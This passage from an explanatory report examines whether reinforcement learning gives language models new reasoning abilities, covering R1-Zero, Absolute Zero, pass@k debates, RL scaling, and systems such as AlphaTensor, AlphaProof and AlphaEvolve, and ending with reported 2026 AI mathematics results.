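where $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $D$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy. The function "clip" keeps $\rho_i$ between the two limits. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, for example, making a right answer more than 1.2 times as likely brings no further benefit. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the whole run.

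AIME is a mathematics competition for US high-school students. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model's answers also grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. DeepSeek had not given the model examples of checking its work, but the pretraining text would have contained some.

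The same approach failed on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics improved, scoring 22.3% after RL, while a version fine-tuned on instructions scored 7.9%. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before OpenAI's o1, so it could not have learned from the reasoning of such models, though it had learned from mathematics written by people.

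DeepSeek also tried the tree search that had worked for AlphaZero. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, and limiting how many were searched could leave the model stuck with poor solutions. AlphaZero had also relied on a value network to judge positions, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that could judge unfinished solutions.

### Why DeepSeek added human-style examples

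R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward didn't discourage this, because it depended only on the final answer and the markers. For the finished product, R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. R1-Zero generated the original solutions, people rewrote some of them, and another language model rewrote more using those as a guide. People then checked the results.

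An early version trained on these human-style examples followed instructions much better but scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek blamed on the small number of examples. After more fine-tuning and RL, the final R1 scored 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language to make its output more readable, although in a separate test this slightly reduced performance on code.

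### Absolute Zero

R1-Zero still needed people to write its questions. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a pretrained model set coding tasks for itself and then solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program reverses a list and removes the first item, so that it turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 1]. The model can practise on this program in three ways:

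- It predicts the output from the program and the input.
- It finds an input that gives the output. Any such input counts, including [1, 2, 7].
- It writes the program from a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs. Other pairs, which it has not seen, test the result.

Python runs each proposed program to find the right output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different results when run twice.

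The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing that task is $1-p$, except that a task it never solves earns 0. For example, a task that it solves one time in four earns 0.75. This reward favours the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, whereas the Kinetix ranking favoured tasks that the agent solved half the time.

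The phrase "zero data" in the paper's full title is accurate only for the RL stage. For that stage, the team supplied one optional example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and no other human questions, answers or worked solutions. But the base models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, had already learned from human text and code. People had also designed Python, the three types of task, the prompts and the rewards.

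Absolute Zero's best-known result came from a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code, whose average over coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human questions averaged 48.6, but it had started from the general version of Qwen2.5. Absolute Zero's gains from that starting point imply an average of about 46.8, so the 57,000 human questions still gave the other model a small advantage.

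The code model's mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points, even though all its practice tasks were programs. This suggests that it learned something more general than how to trace code. Larger models also gained more, with the average score rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Self-play reduced the need for human questions, but the gains depended heavily on the model's pretraining.

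### Measuring what a model can already do

A higher score after RL does not show that the model has a new ability, because the base model may have been able to solve the same problems occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then for one problem

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

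A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and RL makes the model much better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model 15 times more accurate on a single attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test if it has enough attempts. In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one of them:

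$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With one correct answer out of four, pass@2 is $1-3/6$, or 50%.

### The case that RL only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, code and problems with images. RL-trained models did better when they had few attempts, but as the number grew the base models caught up and usually overtook them. In one experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

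| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Given many attempts, another RL-trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more. The team read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of them, so lucky guesses do not explain much of its success. The base model also assigned high probability to solutions the RL-trained model had written, which suggests it could have produced them itself.

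Yue and several colleagues, who also worked on Absolute Zero, explain the limit by comparing language models with Go programs. Pretraining lets a language model find its first rewards, but when the model departs from what it learned in pretraining, it usually produces nonsense and gets no reward. RL then pushes it back towards familiar kinds of solution. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, so it was not constrained in this way.

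Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, did widen coverage. A small model trained on R1's answers beat its base model at every number of attempts. In DeepSeek's tests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers reached a single-attempt accuracy of 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for the same base model after more than 10,000 steps of RL. A small model can therefore acquire new solutions from a stronger one, but this does not explain how the stronger model got them.

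### The evidence for new abilities

One objection is that Yue and colleagues did not train for long enough. In the experiment above, the model produced about 460,000 answers, while R1-Zero produced more than 5 million. ProRL, a project on prolonged RL, trained for about 2,000 steps. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model.

The choice of problems may matter as much as the length of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond its base model's. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked a fixed set of problems that the base model had failed to solve and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL, both in the validation set and in a separate benchmark. Training only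 on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level, while training on easier problems could lower it because the model came to rely too heavily on solutions it already used. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve some hard problems.

It is hard to define a problem that the base model "cannot" solve, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text. A base model with a 0.1% success rate on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts. RL may then make the solution common, even though the base model could already produce it. The useful question is how rare a solution can be before RL has no realistic chance of finding it.

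Another test is whether reinforcement learning helps a model combine skills it already has. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems so that solving one depended on the answer to another. Models trained on two-part problems did much better on three-part problems than models trained on the originals. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 40% to 69%. The model could combine more parts than it had in training, though the parts themselves were familiar.

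This result also shows why greater reliability can matter so much. As in the earlier example of 20 choices in a row, the chances of success at each step multiply, so a modest gain per step can turn near-certain failure into regular success. Even if RL only made each step more reliable, the ability to finish the task is new to anyone using the model.

### The argument in late 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find exactly what RL changes by comparing a small model before and after RL on 120 AIME problems. RL raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is about 90% of the gain from RL. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as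 the RL-trained model did, produced about a third of the gain.

They also tested whether making the base model favour its most likely answers would have the same effect. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power, then rescaled the results to sum to 1. If only two answers were possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, they would become 0.84 and 0.16. This helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. RL had therefore taught the model to make different choices at a few important points, rather than only strengthening its existing preferences, though the base model could continue from those choices by itself.

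Bangera and Gupta (2026) argue in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that RL only sharpens abilities the model already has. They trained small detectors on a 1-billion-parameter model's internal activity and found that RL did not make its reasoning mistakes easier to detect. However, the share of problems the model solved within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9% after RL, whereas Yue and colleagues had usually found no gain. The test is weak evidence for either side, because the base model could already solve nearly all of these school-level problems.

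*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It found that RL mostly reuses the base model's internal features, so the model improves quickly on easy problems and slowly on hard ones. The model can learn to solve new hard problems, but forgets how to solve some easier ones. Its total coverage can rise if it forgets little, but falls if it forgets a lot.

The most plausible account of the evidence so far seems to be that standard RL mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find, but training on hard problems can somewhat expand the range of solutions it finds. Most of these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models, which are much larger and have had far more RL.

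### Returns to more RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure what extra RL buys. For a fixed model and set of training problems, the results followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R$ is the success rate on held-out problems, $C$ the computation used for RL, $R_0$ the starting success rate and $A$ the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Suppose the model starts at 20%, the ceiling is 60% and $B$ is 1. It then scores 40% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 52% with four times as much computation, 58% with 16 times as much and 59% with 64 times as much.

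When the team fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. This makes RL on language models closer to pretraining in predictability, which was part of pretraining's appeal, but its returns eventually level off.

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the base model. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A different training formula also raised it, as did a larger model. Changing the order of problems mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Methods that looked best in short runs sometimes had lower ceilings.

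*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a simpler law, in which each doubling of computation improves performance by the same amount, fits most runs equally well because the runs stop long before the curve flattens. Short runs are therefore little help in estimating the ceiling. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the computation in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

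Laboratories had room to use more computation for RL. Khatri and colleagues point out that R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. OpenAI increased its RL computation more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

### What this means for human data as a ceiling

If RL can only make the base model's existing solutions more likely, human text limits what the model can do, and the RL that most laboratories now use will not remove that limit. Laboratories would need better base models or a way to learn without the habits that come from text, which would strengthen the case for Ineffable Intelligence's plan. But the limit could still be well above what people have achieved, because the base model may have rare solutions that nobody has written down.

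If RL can keep adding abilities, as DeepMind's AlphaProof suggests for formal mathematics, starting from human text need not limit a model, and there is less reason to train from scratch. Progress would then depend on a supply of hard but solvable problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Absolute Zero shows that a model can supply some of the problems itself when it can run code. This method does not help with work such as writing or giving advice, where no program can check the result.

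A third possibility is that RL adds abilities but levels off at a point that depends on the base model. Laboratories would then have to keep improving pretraining too, and a shortage of human text would still slow them down. Khatri and colleagues' results fit this possibility best, since larger models had higher ceilings. But a plateau is not necessarily caused by limited human data, because a change in numerical precision also moved the ceiling by nine points.

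## Which scientific and mathematical systems learn without human data

AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules of chess gave it an exact simulator and a clear result. Some problems in science and mathematics have the same two advantages. A short program can check whether a method for multiplying matrices gives the right answer, and proof-checking software can check whether every step of a proof is valid. Learning from scratch is most likely to have survived since 2020 on problems like these.

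The table sorts the best-known systems by what their networks learned from. In every case people still chose the task and decided what counted as success.

| System | What it learned from | Human examples or text | What checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Its own search, plus random puzzles with known solutions | None | Exact arithmetic |
| Fusion plasma controller (2022) | Its own trials in a physics simulator | None | The simulator, then a real reactor |
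| AlphaDev (2023) | Its own search | None | Tests and measured speed |
| Minimo (2024) | Its own conjectures and proofs | None | A proof checker |
| AlphaGeometry (2024) | 100 million generated theorems | None | A geometry program |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Protein structures and sequences | Laboratory measurements | Further measurements |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Text, code and human proofs, then its own search | Yes | A proof checker |
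| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Text and code, through the Gemini models it uses | Yes | A scoring program |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's models behind the 2026 results | Text and code, then RL | Yes | A proof checker for many results, people for the rest |

### Search without human examples

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the standard way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices uses eight ordinary multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven by multiplying sums of entries and reusing the products. DeepMind's AlphaTensor looks for other methods that use fewer multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search into a one-player game.

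Complex numbers show how the game works on a smaller scale. The product of $a+bi$ and $c+di$ has two parts, $ac-bd$ and $ad+bc$, which seem to need four multiplications. In each move, the player chooses one product and how much of it to add to each part. The game then subtracts that contribution from what the player still has to produce:

| Move | Product | Added to first part | Added to second part | Left to produce |
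|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | $ac-bd$ and $ad+bc$ |
| 1 | $(a+b)(c+d)$ | 0 | 1 | $ac-bd$ and $-ac-bd$ |
| 2 | $ac$ | 1 | −1 | $-bd$ and $-bd$ |
| 3 | $bd$ | −1 | −1 | 0 and 0 |

Each move subtracts one point, so this game scores −3. A player who runs out of moves receives a further penalty, based on an estimate of how many more multiplications the remainder would need. A player who reduces the remainder to zero has written a correct algorithm that uses one multiplication per move.

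For most of the matrix sizes that interested DeepMind, AlphaTensor's game has more than $10^{12}$ possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in Go. AlphaTensor samples moves from its network and examines them with a tree search like AlphaZero's.

The team also trained AlphaTensor on large numbers of randomly generated problems with known solutions. Breaking a matrix problem into products is very hard, but adding up random products to see what problem they solve is easy. Combining these problems with AlphaTensor's own games worked much better than using either alone. AlphaTensor therefore did not learn purely from its own search, though no person wrote the solutions it imitated. Its training took a week on 64 of Google's specialised chips, according to *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023).

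A single network learned all matrix sizes up to 5 × 5. It rediscovered Strassen's method and reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 nonequivalent ways to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known only one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) reported that people soon built on these results.

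AlphaDev applied the same approach to sorting. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), an agent built short programs one processor instruction at a time, starting from nothing. It earned reward for sorting test sequences correctly and for using fewer instructions or running faster. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human program, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. For four numbers, it only matched the human program.

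In one step that AlphaDev shortened, the standard program finds the smallest of three numbers, A, B and C. AlphaDev compared only A and B, which is enough because an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C. The maintainers of a standard C++ library used by several million people adopted AlphaDev's programs for three, four and five numbers.

RL has also worked on physical equipment. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network to control the plasma in a fusion reactor. The network learned entirely in a simulator, then controlled the real plasma without further training, adjusting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. Sutton objects to this kind of human-built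 simulator, but physicists already had good equations for the plasma, and the agent had only one task.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia et al., 2024) introduced Minimo, the closest system to an AlphaZero for mathematics. Minimo starts with a network with random weights and the axioms of one field, such as arithmetic or group theory. The network writes a conjecture, using software that ensures it is well-formed, and then searches for a proof. Training favours conjectures that are hard for the current network but still provable. When a search fails, Minimo learns from the smaller facts it proved along the way.

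Over several rounds, Minimo's conjectures became harder and it proved more of them. It also improved at proving textbook theorems it had not trained on, though these were elementary and far below competition level. Difficulty also seems a poor guide to what is worth proving, since a convoluted statement about adding zeros can be hard for a beginner but have no use. Minimo has no equivalent of the chess opponent that can beat AlphaZero when the skills it has learned are useless.

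### Generated theorems and measured proteins

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024), Trinh and colleagues trained AlphaGeometry's language model on theorems generated by a program, without using any human-language text. The program draws a random diagram, deduces every fact it can, and then works backwards from each fact to find which parts of the diagram its proof needs.

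Sometimes a proof needs a point that the theorem does not mention. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC. The usual proof that the angles at B and C are equal adds the midpoint of BC, which splits the triangle into two matching halves. Software can deduce the rest once the midpoint is added, but it has infinitely many points to choose from. The language model learned to suggest useful points by training on about 9 million generated proofs that added points in this way.

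AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, while the best earlier program solved 10. It shows that a network can reach a high level in one field of mathematics without human proofs. The method requires a field where a program can deduce most of what follows from a diagram, and people supplied the deduction rules. Number theory and combinatorics are less suited to this kind of deduction.

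DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from data that people had gathered, though almost none of that data was about people. Its network trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and on the sequences of related proteins from many species. Related sequences help because positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. Self-play was not an option because no simulator was fast and accurate enough to replace the measurements.

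### AlphaProof, stage by stage

AlphaGeometry's deduction rules don't cover most of mathematics. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for the rest, started from human text. Its environment is Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can check. A user starts with a statement and applies short commands called tactics. For example, to prove that some prime number is larger than $n$, one tactic might define $p$ as the smallest factor of $n!+1$ greater than 1. Lean then adds $p$ to the list of known objects and displays what remains to prove.

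Lean therefore provides the exact result of each step and a final verdict, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. But *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that every game of chess starts from the same position, while mathematics has no single starting point from which self-play could reach all its problems. AlphaProof needed a large supply of problems, which its designers got from people.

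| Stage | What AlphaProof used | Amount | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Public code and mathematical text | 300 billion tokens, read about 50 times | not given |
| Imitation | Steps from human proofs in Lean | 300,000 steps | 10 chip-days |
| Translation | Human problems, which a language model turned into Lean | 1 million problems, 80 million Lean statements | 100,000 chip-days |
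| Main RL | Its own proofs and disproofs | About 1 million training steps | 80,000 chip-days |
| Learning at test time | Variations on the problem it has to solve | Hundreds of thousands per problem | Up to 500 chip-days per problem |

A chip-day is one of Google's specialised chips running for a day.

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network takes the current state of a proof as input, suggests tactics, and estimates how many steps remain. It learned programming syntax and mathematical language in pretraining, which Hubert and colleagues call an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. Those proofs came from Mathlib, a public library in which mathematicians have written much of their subject in Lean. By imitating these proofs, the network learned which tactics experts use and how long proofs tend to be.

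The translation stage also began with human work, as experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. The team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on these translations and on others the team generated from them. The original million problems ranged from middle-school exercises to Olympiad questions, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). AlphaProof helped check the translator by trying to prove that a new translation was equivalent to an expert's. The final translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 Olympiad problems on its first attempt.

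A wrong translation can still be useful, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. If the translator leaves out the condition that $n$ is positive, and the statement is false when $n$ is 0, AlphaProof can practise by finding that exception. The team could therefore use 80 million statements without checking them all.

In the main RL stage, each tactic subtracts one point from the score, which favours short proofs. If a tactic splits a goal into parts, the score counts only the part that needs the most tactics. For example, if the two parts need 3 and 7 more tactics, the score before the split is −8, not −11. This encourages the network to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

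The search uses a formula close to MuZero's, but it first turns the estimated number of remaining steps into a value between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma^{-V(s,a)-1}$$

Here $V$ is minus the number of steps left. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a tactic that leads to a four-step proof has a value of $0.9^3$, or 0.73, and one that leads to a ten-step proof has a value of 0.39. The search tries promising tactics more often. It also samples new tactics at points it visits often, because the network cannot list every possible tactic in advance.

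As in XLand, the system prioritizes problems that the agent sometimes solves over those it has mastered or keeps failing. It also allows a longer search after each failure, up to a limit. The network trains only on successful proofs and disproofs, but 10% of each training batch still comes from the human proofs in Mathlib, so AlphaProof continues to imitate human proofs throughout training.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains further on the problem it is trying to solve. Guided by examples, Gemini generates variations of the problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on these and the original. AlphaProof solved 33.2% of past Olympiad problems outside geometry with two chip-minutes of search per problem, 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of extra training per problem.

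DeepMind tested an earlier version of AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts translated five of the six problems into Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the other, a geometry problem. Four of the five translated problems required an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. After two to three days of training on each problem, AlphaProof solved three, including one that only five human contestants had solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

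AlphaProof improved greatly during RL, so it did much more than repeat the proofs it was trained on. DeepMind has not reported a version that skipped pretraining and the human proofs, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. Later systems also used pretrained models. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. Aristotle reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with a language model and tree search.

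### Matrix multiplication after AlphaTensor

In 2025 DeepMind returned to matrix multiplication with AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a user supplies a starting program and a function that scores results. Gemini 2.0 models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes, the function scores the new programs, and the good ones are kept for later rounds. The models' weights stay fixed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the models supplying the variation and the user's function doing the selecting.

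AlphaTensor trained a network to search for matrix algorithms, while AlphaEvolve wrote a program to do the search. This program found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. AlphaTensor had already found a method with 47, but that method works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 and more terms cancel.

AlphaEvolve also handled a wider range of problems than AlphaTensor, whose network and game were useful only for problems of one form. Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on about 20%. It needed little redesign because its models could already write code, though the scoring still took people a lot of work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months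 finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

Neither system had come close to settling the main theoretical question, which is how the cost of multiplication grows as matrices become very large. A small method gives a partial answer. A large matrix can serve as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks, each of which is a smaller matrix to multiply by the same method. If the method uses $R$ multiplications for an $n \times n$ matrix, repeating it on smaller and smaller blocks multiplies two $N \times N$ matrices in about

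$$N^{\log_n R}$$

operations. With $n=4$ and $R=49$, the exponent is about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$, is the lowest growth rate that any family of methods can approach.

| Result | Year | Multiplications for 4 × 4 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | | 64 | 3 |
| Strassen, applied twice | 1969 | 49 | 2.81 |
| AlphaTensor, modulo 2 only | 2022 | 47 | 2.78 |
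| AlphaEvolve, complex numbers | 2025 | 48 | 2.79 |
| Best indirect proof before AI assistance | 2025 | none | 2.371339 |
| The same approach with AlphaEvolve's help | 2026 | none | 2.371177 |
| OpenAI's model | 2026 | none | 2.25 |

AlphaTensor's method with 47 multiplications was a record for small matrices, but its exponent was far above what mathematicians had already proved possible. They had used indirect arguments, which don't start from a good 4 × 4 method, to show that a family of methods with an exponent below 2.4 must exist. No 4 × 4 method could give an exponent that low. It would need about 23 multiplications to reach 2.25, and a lower bound by Markus Bläser shows that at least 28 are necessary.

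In August 2026, AlphaEvolve helped lower the matrix multiplication exponent slightly. For 40 years, mathematicians had lowered it with the laser method, which by then involved a large numerical optimisation problem. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, solved a version with 7 million adjustable numbers, up from about 25,000, using the kind of method used to train neural networks. AlphaEvolve then refined the optimiser. Together these changes lowered the exponent by 0.000162, and about 40% of that came from AlphaEvolve.

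OpenAI's model made a reduction about 750 times as large. In a preprint of 2 October, it proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how researchers re-proved the result and extended it to every kind of number system. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives a proof that constructs the methods directly, as a sequence of Strassen-style identities whose exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4. This links the exponent to the finite identities that AlphaTensor searched for. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm.

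On 24 November, OpenAI released the other half, a 111-page proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. The proof assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress a certain kind of network repeatedly, until the network is smaller than a separate theorem allows. The proof also established a new limit on circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that this was the first such limit to grow faster than the length of the list, and that two outside mathematicians noticed it before OpenAI did.

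AlphaTensor could not have produced this second proof. Each game it wins gives one algorithm, but a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm, and the game has no moves for proving such a general claim. The new proof is of little help with small matrices. It sets a minimum of $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices, which is only 12 for 4 × 4 matrices.

### Whether text-trained models can discover anything new

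The model proved that the exponent is not 2, contradicting the most common opinion in its training text. This is evidence against the view that a model trained on text can only rearrange what people have written, a stronger version of Silver and Sutton's earlier argument that new theorems can't be in existing data.

The matrix results are in a collection of 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts, which solve or make progress on 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). The three papers OpenAI withdrew a day later were in algebraic geometry and shared a sign error, and Lean had not checked them.

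Some apparent discoveries by AI had already been published. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems set by Paul Erdős, and that 14 were already in earlier papers. This is a good reason to search the literature before crediting a model with a discovery. But earlier publication can't explain results on famous problems that specialists had followed for decades, because they would have noticed an existing solution.

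Anthropic provided another test on 2 December with a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. For example, rotating ordinary space around a vertical axis moves most points but maps the axis onto itself, so the axis is an invariant subspace. The problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved type on the infinite-dimensional spaces called Hilbert spaces has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace. Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the paper is only five pages long.

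An outside group, Go Check Yourself, rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and ran it through three separate checkers. Its report, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), found that the proof passed all three and that the formal statement matched the real problem about Hilbert spaces, not a weakened version.

Claude had relevant human work to draw on. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces in spaces more general than Hilbert spaces, and their work is probably in the training data of any model trained on mathematical text. Mathematicians had the same papers but had not built one in a Hilbert space. The counterexample is new by any ordinary standard, but it doesn't suggest that a model could have found it without knowing the earlier work.

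OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed little about how they trained these models. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said an earlier set of ten results came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens at the company's public prices. A later post on the same blog, *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reported that the October model was given about 4,000 problems, usually with one prompt per problem. Maier and Faisal attribute the exponent proof to an unnamed internal model, and Go Check Yourself attributes the counterexample to an internal Claude research model, whose work Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed.

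Both companies pretrain their models on human text and then use a great deal of RL, and nothing they have published suggests that these models were exceptions. They have not said how much of the RL used mathematics or proof checkers. The results therefore refute the claim that a model trained first on human text cannot go beyond it, though RL may account for much of this.

### What a proof checker replaces

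A proof checker such as Lean can judge each attempt without a person. It also gives a better reward than checking the final answer, the method DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still earn full reward. Lean rejects an invalid step as soon as the model tries it, so every step in a finished proof is sound.

The checker verifies only the statement it receives. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's October release did not state the theorem from the accompanying paper. Maier points out that the Lean version of the exponent result covers only methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper also allows division. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, and both depend on definitions that people wrote, many of them in Mathlib.

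A proof can also be correct without people understanding it. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof would fill more than 250,000 pages. Novaknown counted 17.4 million lines of Lean, which six checkers accepted and no human had read.

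Minimo, like AlphaProof, learned from a proof checker, which shows that this kind of learning does not require a model to begin with human text. But Minimo lacked a way to reach advanced problems, which a network with random weights almost never solves by chance. AlphaProof's first successes depended on human proofs and mathematical writing, and human problems supplied it with worthwhile statements to prove.

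Systems that learn only from their own search have largely disappeared from the leading work on general mathematics. They are still used where a problem can be framed as a game with a fixed set of moves and an exact score, as in finding sorting programs and multiplying small matrices, or where engineers have a good simulator, as in plasma control. AlphaEvolve now competes with them on small matrices, where it improved on the best known methods for 14 sizes without a specialised network.

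Generated examples remain useful in closed fields such as geometry, and large systems now use them to supplement human text, as AlphaProof does with variations on a problem. Biology still needs measurements because neither search nor text can reveal how an unfamiliar protein folds unless somebody has first measured many others.

A person still chooses the question in nearly all of these systems. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones. They regard giving AI a sense of which ideas are interesting as an open problem. Minimo's reward for difficulty was an early attempt to provide that sense without human examples.

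## Whether the shift to language models was contingent

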